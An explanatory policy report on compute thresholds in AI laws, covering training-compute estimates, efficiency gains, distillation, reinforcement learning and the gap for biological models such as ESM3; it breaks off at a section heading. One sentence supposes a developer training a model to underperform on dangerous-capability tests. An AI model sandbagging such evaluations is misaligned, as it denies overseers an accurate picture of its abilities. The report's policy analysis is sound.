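A developer can estimate the training compute of a typical language model by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by 6. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

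For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

Training a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, on the same amount of data would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The table compares both models with the three sets of rules, using Heim and Koessler's prices.

| Rule | Threshold | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
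|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Below, at 63% of the line | Above, at 3.6 times the line |
| US order | 10^26 operations | Below, at 6.3% | Below, at 36% |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Below both, at a cost of about $4.4 million | Below both, at about $26 million |

The developer of the smaller model would reach the European threshold by training the model on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. It would need about 238 trillion to reach the American threshold.

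The formula covers only the main training run. The EU act's aggregation rule also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. They argue that research linking compute to performance is based on that run, and that the same model is often fine-tuned many times by other companies, each of which would have to measure the compute again. The largest share they knew of for fine-tuning a language model was about 14 per cent of the main run, so counting it would rarely change whether a model crossed the threshold. Whether or not fine-tuning is counted, the threshold largely fails to reflect the ability it adds.

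### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that more compute usually reduces a model's prediction errors, that fewer errors usually mean more ability, and that more ability usually means more risk. They called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and proposed using it only to decide which models to examine. The results of that examination would determine what precautions the developer had to take. Supporters of compute thresholds did not claim at the time that a model became dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

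Transformer, an AI policy publication, argued that testing every new model would require thousands of expensive evaluations, mostly of models very unlikely to be dangerous. Large developers could afford this, but many start-ups could not. Regulators could instead set a compute threshold above GPT-4 and below the next generation of models, test any model that crossed it, and raise it if they found nothing dangerous. Other filters, such as the number of users, could be applied only after a model's release.

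Supporters also thought a compute threshold would be hard to dodge. Nvidia could slow down a chip's links and still sell a useful product, but a developer that used less compute with the same training method would get a weaker model. Test scores seemed easier to manipulate, because a developer could train a model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. Cloud companies bill customers for the hours they use chips, so they could help check a developer's compute figures without seeing the model.

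Transformer argued that secret training was unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government about it. This reasonably answers the fear of evasion, but more efficient training methods could still lawfully keep a capable model below the threshold. The law journal article cited estimates that better methods had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, an ability that first required 10^26 operations would require only 10^25 about two and a half years later.

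### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support a fixed threshold. Hooker led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere at the time, and the company made the same case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

Hooker pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily beat Falcon 180B, which had more than 20 times as many parameters. A small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than a large one trained on little, so such comparisons do not always count against a compute threshold. By the formula above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens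 takes only 4.2 × 10^23. But the comparison of Llama and Falcon does support her argument. Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, which means Falcon was the weaker model despite using roughly five times as much compute.

She attributed much of the recent progress to better data and training methods. Developers can also let a finished model do more computation when it answers a question, for example by working through a problem in steps, but a threshold on training compute does not count this. Transformer acknowledged the problem, which OpenAI's o1 model had recently made more obvious. It suggested counting that computation too, or also covering any model as capable as those above the threshold, as some drafts of SB 1047 had done. The second suggestion would solve the problem, but developers would no longer know in advance whether the rule applied to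 them.

Supporters and critics of compute thresholds drew opposite conclusions from the difficulty of predicting what a larger model will be able to do. Versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps partly result from how the tests are scored. Supporters saw the possibility of surprises as a reason to examine the largest models first. Hooker replied that if nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, nobody can justify choosing 10^26 over some other number. This is a strong objection to treating the threshold as a measure of danger, but a weaker one to using it as a filter, which can be useful if the models above it are more likely to have new and dangerous abilities than those below.

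She also noted that some known harms, such as producing abusive text or revealing private information from the training data, get worse as models grow but already occur in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. Transformer agreed that compute thresholds were unsuited to many present-day harms. They disagreed mainly about future risks, such as help with biological weapons, where evidence was scarce.

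Hooker's other complaint was that the rules did not specify how to count operations, so developers could choose a method that kept them below the threshold. This problem was easier to fix. Heim and Koessler also noted the lack of a standard method, but thought the details mattered little while training compute was growing fourfold a year. That is true for models far above or below the threshold, but the details would matter to a developer close to it.

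Hooker proposed replacing the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with several measures of performance. If 200 developers each released one model in a year and the rule covered the top 5 per cent, it would apply to ten models, however large they were. The rule would keep up with growth in compute without a new vote. But a developer could not be sure before training whether the rule would cover its model, because that would depend on what competitors released. A percentile would also exempt a model with a dangerous ability once enough larger models had appeared, even if the ability was no less dangerous. Heim and Koessler saw reasons to lower a fixed threshold as training became more efficient, or to raise it if covered models proved harmless. They replied that Hooker's paper raised relevant problems but paid too little attention to the limited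 role of a first filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats her objection and adds distillation as another way for capable models to stay below a threshold.

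## Capable models trained with less compute, 2024 to 2026

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a better model than its GPT-4.5 of six months earlier, although GPT-5's main training run had used less computation. Each previous GPT model had needed far more than the one before. On that pattern GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

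The case for compute thresholds depended on models below the threshold usually being weaker than models above it. This was a reasonable assumption when the European Union drafted its AI Act, because pretraining, the main training run, then took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, and a larger run reliably produced a stronger model. In a joint 2025 article, the research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind argued that this relationship between compute and capability was breaking down.

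### Better training methods

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale of ability so they could compare old and new models that had no test in common. They estimated that better methods made training about six times as efficient each year, compared with an earlier estimate of about 2.5 times a year (a doubling every nine months).

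If a capability takes *C* operations today and efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, it will take *C*/*g*^*t* operations after *t* years. The table applies both rates to a capability that first needed 10^26 operations.

| Time since the capability first appeared | Operations needed at 2.5 times a year | Operations needed at six times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One year | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
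| Two years | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, the requirement falls from 10^26 to the European threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months. At either rate, a law with a threshold of 10^26 could drift, covering the first model with some dangerous ability but missing an equally capable one a year later. To keep up with the faster rate, lawmakers would have to divide the threshold by six every year. Each cut would also cover weaker models whose developers had not adopted the new methods.

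Small training runs may gain less than this calculation implies, because many new methods help more as training runs grow (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of four in a run of 10^25. But even if the gain in the second year of the table were fourfold instead of sixfold, the requirement would fall to about 4.2 × 10^24, still well below the European threshold.

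Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training runs on the forum LessWrong, guessed in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that new methods in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in compute. If so, a developer could use 10^26 operations to match a model that had taken 3 × 10^26.

A rule based on the number of operations does not capture these gains, because a more efficient method uses fewer operations. If only pretraining methods had changed, lawmakers could update the threshold periodically, as Epoch AI's joint article notes. But developers have also moved much of the work outside pretraining.

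### Distillation and synthetic data

In an early demonstration of distillation, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and only 3 per cent of the training compute. Leading developers now distill models routinely. Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, to help train the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the rules typically count only the compute used to train the student, not the compute used to train the teacher and produce its outputs.

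Unlike President Biden's order, the European act counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this material with GPT-4o took about 25 per cent as much computation as pretraining, an unusually large share. Adding 25 per cent would bring a model pretrained with 8 × 10^24 operations up to the European threshold, but most models would stay on the same side of it. The count leaves out the computation used to train GPT-4o, without which the material would have been much less useful.

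Synthetic data is also becoming harder to define. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in 2025, used other models to create whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to check, filter and expand existing data. It is unclear how much of this computation a rule about generating data should count.

Distillation can also help companies in countries where a threshold does not apply. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, because Chinese companies also benefit from published research, methods that American companies have already shown to work, and stolen secrets.

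### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Developers have used it since 2024 to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's o1 was one of the first. Epoch AI compared o1 with GPT-4o, the model it believes o1 was built from. Scores rose from 48 per cent for GPT-4o to 77 per cent for o1 on a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on competition mathematics. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, although part of the improvement came from letting o1 reason for longer.

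The Chinese company DeepSeek published clearer figures in 2025. Its R1-Zero model scored 10 per cent on a mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71 per cent after 8,000 training steps. These steps used about a fifth as much compute as the model's pretraining.

The European act counts this computation but gives every operation the same weight. A developer could spend 9 × 10^24 operations on pretraining and a tenth as many on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The model might still improve as much as o1 did. According to Epoch AI, the rules also leave out the computation for reward models, which are separate models that score the main model's attempts during training.

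The effect is visible in figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, answered in December with its own loss figures. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss misses the effect of reinforcement learning, and compared loss with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

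| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predicted text almost equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but scored lower than both reasoning models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also predicted text nearly equally well, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

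Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Loss reflects better pretraining methods, which a count of operations misses. But a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining might push them towards more reinforcement learning. He preferred combining tests of finished models with outside auditors and other checks.

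Pretraining still matters. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that period came from other sources. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2.

Reinforcement learning may also explain why AI progress sped up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after about April 2024 as in the two years before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025 when it adopted reinforcement learning on a large scale. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with its research. Neither explanation requires a larger pretraining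 run.

Reinforcement learning takes little compute now, but that will change if developers keep expanding it. In 2025 Epoch AI's joint article estimated that the compute used for it was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. At that pace, reinforcement learning would soon make up most of a model's training compute and push more models over the thresholds. Its growth would then have to slow because developers have a limited supply of chips.

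### Computation when people use a model

A trained model can use many times more computation per answer if it reasons for longer. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer, and about a hundred times as many if it first generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning.

Tools also make models more capable. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, scored much higher in Epoch AI's comparison when it could use tools. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model far better at programming by connecting it to other software and data. Thresholds based on training compute do not account for tools or longer reasoning.

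These gains cost money each time someone uses them, unlike better training, which improves every answer. A person who steals or downloads a model still needs enough chips to run it for a long time. Running it that long may be affordable for a few valuable tasks, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan also disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and many had taken considerably less. backslashN cites a clarification by Anthropic that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar guess, that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of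 progress.

So a model can be among the best in the world and still fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations, which the United States set in 2023 for models more advanced than any then in existence. The disclosure is weaker evidence about the European threshold of 10^25, because a model could use considerably less than 10^26 operations and still exceed it. There may also be exceptions, since Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26.

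Kaplan added that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Nesov's calculations show how such an error can arise. Outsiders have to infer a model's size from clues such as its price and the likely profit on each answer, and then guess how much data the developer used. Nesov had assumed that the Opus 4 models used about 650 billion parameters for each token and trained on 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. The usual formula then gives

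6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) = 3.0 × 10^26 operations.

After the disclosure, Nesov suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) = 7.3 × 10^25 operations.

Changing two plausible assumptions lowers the model's estimated training compute from three times the 10^26 threshold to below it. A regulator relying on public information could easily misjudge whether a model exceeds the threshold.

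### What outsiders can check

An inspector with access to a company's records can do better. From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave the evaluation organisation METR internal data that included the compute used for different kinds of training. But Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said that publishing the details would help competitors speed up, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Information that would let outsiders verify a low compute figure might also show other developers how to train with less compute.

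Checking is harder still when a developer does not cooperate. Some proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring all large clusters of chips. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 40,000 A100s to finish in three months at the chips' rated speed, and a run of 10^25 would need about 4,000. Real training is less efficient, so both runs would need more chips, but the smaller cluster would still be a tenth the size of the larger one and much easier to overlook. Developers can also spread training over many sites, which makes a large run harder to recognise from any one of them.

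backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for such agreements. One proposal, known as Plan A, would make new training methods public on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If much smaller clusters are enough, the assumption fails. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. That would make secret training difficult for now, but another year of sixfold gains would reduce the requirement to 1.7 × 10^25.

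### More models above a fixed line

Better methods let capable models stay below a fixed threshold, but higher spending increases the number of models above it. The European threshold of 10^25 operations covered only a handful of models in 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26.

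Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. It projected more than 200 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 depending on investment and the number of developers. The first such model in its data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

These projections count models differently than a law might. Epoch AI includes only notable models, such as those that are widely used or set a record. It counts DeepSeek's R1 and the model DeepSeek developed it from as one, because they share a pretraining run. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

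Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the projection for 2027 may be too high. The projection assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing about 4.6-fold a year, and its data include estimates of training compute that companies have not confirmed. If other developers have also used less compute than outsiders thought, fewer models than expected have passed 10^26. The longer-term problem remains, because a company can use the compute it saves on one training run for a larger one.

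Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that rises with the largest training run and covers every model within a factor of ten of it. Such a threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. It would keep the regulator's workload manageable but, like Hooker's percentile, could exempt models that were still dangerous. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, and an estimate four times too high would make the threshold four times too high.

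### Reasons for smaller training runs

Developers have strong commercial reasons to use less compute. For GPT-5, Transformer cites a shortage of chips and the discovery of ways to improve a model with less compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 for a run of 10^27 operations. The run would probably have occupied about half its chips for three months, while OpenAI needed them to serve customers and run experiments. GPT-4.5 had also been disappointing, especially at programming, so a much larger run looked like a poor use of chips.

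Regulation probably does not explain OpenAI's choice. The American order was no longer in force, and OpenAI would probably have had to train GPT-5 with less than half the compute it used for GPT-4 to stay below the European threshold.

Anthropic's figures do not reveal a motive either, since a smaller run saves money and produces the model sooner, whatever the law says.

Public compute estimates are too rough to test for avoidance as Sneeringer and Key's study of hog farms did, by looking for models bunching just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations after a law took effect. An error as large as the one Nesov corrected would make a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations appear to have used more than 3 × 10^26, which would hide any bunching. Researchers would need the developers' own compute figures, and probably their planning documents too, since there are still few large models and many ordinary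 reasons to limit their size.

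## Biological AI models and the definition of general-purpose AI, 2023 to 2026

Some AI models fall far below the compute thresholds because they deal with a narrow subject. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, according to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024). This is roughly a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Yet in its 2024 announcement, *ESM3*, the company said it believed no biological model had ever been trained with more computation.

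ESM3 is a biological AI model, meaning that it was trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, rather than on general text. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model from 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Other models propose new proteins for a given purpose. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, works with DNA. A smaller group of models predicts properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads.

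EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 to predict hidden parts of a protein's sequence, shape or function. A scientist can enter part of a description, and the model supplies the rest. The company used it to design a fluorescent protein, like those that make jellyfish glow. It made 96 of the model's first designs in a laboratory and found one that glowed dimly and was unlike any known protein. It then made 96 variations on that protein. The best was about as bright as natural versions, although its sequence was only 58 per cent similar to that of the closest known fluorescent protein.

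A chatbot might help a beginner understand methods that experts already know. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that some biological tools could also extend what experts can do and make deadlier attacks possible. The two kinds of model also work together. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), AI agents can already choose and run several biological tools, which may let people with less training use them.

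Compute also seems to be a poorer guide to ability in biology. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey, concluded that a shortage of good data holds biological models back more than a shortage of compute. EvolutionaryScale found that larger versions of ESM3 solved harder design problems. But according to Epoch AI, the largest protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialised models like AlphaFold, which is itself an important tool. Heim and Koessler acknowledged in 2024 that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and expected other kinds of regulation to deal with part of the problem.

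### The lower threshold of 2023

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", lower than the general threshold of 10^26. Both thresholds triggered the same reporting duties.

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* compared the lower threshold with existing models. More than a dozen were within a factor of ten of it. One, xTrimoPGLM-100B, was well above it, with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data:

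6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 operations.

xTrimoPGLM's developers, Tsinghua University and the company BioMap, were Chinese and had finished training it in June 2023, so an American reporting rule would hardly have affected them. The rule applied more clearly to the largest ESM3 model, which took more than ten times the threshold of 10^23 operations to train. Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, would have passed the threshold after about 420 billion tokens, and the Arc Institute trained it on trillions. But the institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule.

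The threshold would probably have missed the version of ESM3 that anyone can download, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Training that version on one pass through the 771 billion distinct tokens in ESM3's training data would take about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, a fifteenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) attributes 1.07 × 10^24 operations to this small version, but the developers' own paper gives that figure for the largest one. EvolutionaryScale offers the larger versions only through its own service, which has safety filters, so the version the order would have covered was harder to misuse than the downloadable one.

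The word "primarily" created another gap. Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its training data included protein and gene databases. Most of the data was text, so the lower threshold probably did not apply. Epoch AI pointed out that a language model trained with 10^25 operations could include all 7 billion or so known protein sequences in its training data without meeting either threshold. There is no sign that any developer did this, but one could also have added text to a biological data set until biology made up less than half of it, much as a plant can dilute a listed chemical below the declarable concentration.

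No federal rule for biological models replaced the lower threshold. The Trump administration focused on a later stage, when someone orders the DNA. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen orders and customers, and for enforcement instead of voluntary promises, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity guide to the AI Action Plan*. The 2026 policy on dangerous research does not replace the threshold either, because it excludes most purely computational work.

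### Definitions built on generality

Most current AI laws would probably not cover a biological model even a thousand times larger than ESM3, because they apply only to models that can do many kinds of task. The European act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A model that doesn't meet this definition cannot be classed as posing systemic risk, however much compute was used to train it, so the act's stricter duties do not apply.

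The act does not explain what generality means. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* provided a working test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose that number because it is roughly the amount of computation developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a lot of data. It happens to match the American threshold for biology. The largest ESM3 model meets the compute criterion but not the other one, because it generates proteins.

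The Commission wanted a test that many developers could apply easily. It also argued that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models outside the definition include some trained with 10^24 operations to play chess or to model weather or physical systems. None of the examples is biological, but ESM3 is more like them than like a chatbot.

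A developer could not be certain of the exclusion, because the guidelines are not binding and allow exceptions for unusually general models. Recital 98, part of the act's explanatory introduction, treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by a common method. That arguably describes even the small ESM3. The act's criteria for designating a model also mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, but the Commission can designate only a model that already counts as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

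*California SB 53*, signed in September 2025, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The law does not define "broad" or "generality". The state could argue that billions of proteins from every kind of organism are a broad data set, but it would struggle to show that a model producing only proteins has general output.

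The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models made by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. From 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year to keep them focused on the frontier, so it might not recommend adding specialised models.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally covered any AI model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, whether or not it was general-purpose. It exempted universities doing academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*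 (2026), use California's three-part definition of a foundation model. Because New York rewrote the whole act to follow California's, it may well have dropped coverage of biological models by accident.

| Rule | Models covered | Compute threshold | A biological model trained with 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 (revoked) | Any model | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Covered |
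| EU AI Act with the 2025 guidelines | General-purpose models, normally those that generate language, or images or video from text | 10^23 for basic duties, 10^25 for systemic risk | Probably outside |
| SB 53 | Foundation models | 10^26 | Probably outside |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Any model | 10^26 and $100 million | Covered if it cost enough |
| RAISE Act as amended | Foundation models | 10^26 | Probably outside |

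### How dangerous the models are

The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading biological AI tools for their Global Risk Index. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, reports that they scored each tool on its potential for misuse, its maturity and how easy it is to obtain. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as red, for high concern, and 15 as amber, meaning that each needs a closer look. Several of the red tools could, for example, predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. The index does not name the tools, which avoids guiding attackers to them but makes the ratings hard for outsiders to check.

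For its 2026 survey of precautions, Epoch AI used language models to sift about 34,000 papers and found 1,196 biology-related models released since September 2024. It checked 72 prominent models and every reported safeguard by hand. Only 3.2 per cent of the models had any documented safeguard, and 2.5 per cent had a documented risk assessment. Among the leading chatbots in the database, 95 per cent had safeguards, compared with 1.4 per cent of the other models. Many of the other models probably could not help anyone cause serious harm, so a missing safeguard is not always a failing. But these figures do mean that AI laws mostly cover developers who already take precautions.

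Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based this judgment on the model's documentation rather than experiments, and acknowledge that their scheme groups many practical obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding detection, into a single step.

Sceptics give those obstacles more weight. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued that current biological tools were unlikely to add much to the real-world risk, and that researchers had few sound ways to assess it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, takes a position in between and considers the need for laboratories, equipment and trained staff a real but weakening barrier. The sceptics' view is partly compatible with the index, because a tool can have a worrying ability that few people could turn into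 a weapon. Neither the index nor Epoch AI's survey measured whether people achieve more in a laboratory with a biological model than without one.

### The case for open models

Scientists have strong reasons to share biological models. Epoch AI put the cost of a training run of 10^24 operations in the high millions of dollars, more than most university groups could spend. These groups can instead adapt an existing model, as the developers of 253 of the 1,196 models in the survey did. The most common starting point was ESM-2, the predecessor of ESM3, and dozens of later models would have needed another base if its developers had kept it private.

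EvolutionaryScale argues that openness speeds up research and helps people understand the risks. It has a commercial interest in scientists adopting its models, but its examples are concrete. Researchers have used earlier ESM models to improve antibodies and to predict which genetic mutations cause disease. BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted one to study the coronavirus, and the adapted model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Open models have kept advancing. In May 2026 the non-profit Biohub released several that design proteins to bind to chosen targets, which could lead to new drugs. BioPharm International (2026) noted, however, that Biohub had not published performance figures for them.

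The dispute is difficult partly because vaccine makers want to know which mutations will help a virus, such as a coronavirus, escape immunity, and the Global Risk Index gave red ratings to tools that predict those mutations. Developers cannot take back a model's parameters after publishing them, and users can often undo safeguards with further training.

### Remedies for specialised models

Restoring a separate compute threshold for biology would be the simplest remedy, but a threshold of 10^23 operations would miss small open models, and one low enough to catch them would also cover many harmless academic projects. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposed regulating only a narrow set of advanced models, including those trained on very large amounts of biological data with more than, for example, 10^26 operations. The largest biological training runs in Epoch AI's 2026 survey used about a hundredth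 as many operations. Epoch AI had earlier measured growth of eight- to tenfold a year, which would have closed that gap in about two years, but its *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found that growth had slowed after 2021.

The European Commission could bring biological models under the AI Act without a new law. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, suggests that it clarify that "language" includes the language of proteins and DNA. The guidelines already count computer code as text, which supports this reading slightly, but their reference to communicating and reasoning is plainly about human language. Hopkins's more convincing alternative is for the Commission to use the exception for unusually general models and define what generality means within biology. Qureshi and colleagues recommend that it designate ESM3 as a systemic risk and revise the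 guidelines. They also consider amending the act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose. That would address the problem most directly but take much longer.

Tests of what a model can do are a more direct guide to risk, but they are still rare in biology. Only 2.3 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's survey had reported tests for dangerous abilities. *AI and biosecurity* argued that voluntary assessment would not be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, often know little about biosecurity and have no standard method to follow. Compulsory tests would need a standard method, and probably public money for university laboratories. RAND plans to update its assessments continually, because developers keep releasing new tools and ratings soon become outdated.

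Controls on training data would target the scarcer ingredient. The developers of Evo 2 and the open ESM3 left out certain viral sequences, and both models did worse on tests involving viruses. Such exclusions need not remove much useful data, as viruses account for only about 2 per cent of the entries in one major protein database. But most existing data is already public, and anyone who has it can train an open model further to restore the missing ability. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that a model may also learn about viruses from related sequences, which would make removing viral data less effective. Controls therefore make most sense for new and especially sensitive data. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Guerra, of RAND, proposes giving only legitimate scientists access to the data most open to misuse,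 and notes that this could slow research.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA avoids the need to define which AI models are dangerous. A designed virus or toxin is harmless until someone makes it, and a supplier can check an order regardless of whether the design came from a chatbot, a small open model or a person. But the American rules apply only to federally funded buyers and their suppliers. A biological model can also design a protein that works like a known one but has a very different sequence, as EvolutionaryScale's model did with a fluorescent protein. Screening software that looks for close matches to known threats could miss a harmful protein designed this way. To catch it, suppliers would have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, and would probably need biological AI models to do so.

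## Revenue tests, modified models and the dispute over the line, 2025 to 2026

Most laws on advanced AI still start with the number of operations used to train a model, but since 2025 lawmakers have added other tests. Some cover models that the operation count would miss, such as one that a company makes by modifying someone else's. Others exempt companies with little revenue. The European Union has focused on covering more models, while American states have focused on exempting small companies, so a developer can face the strictest rules in Europe and none in California.

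### Modified models in Europe

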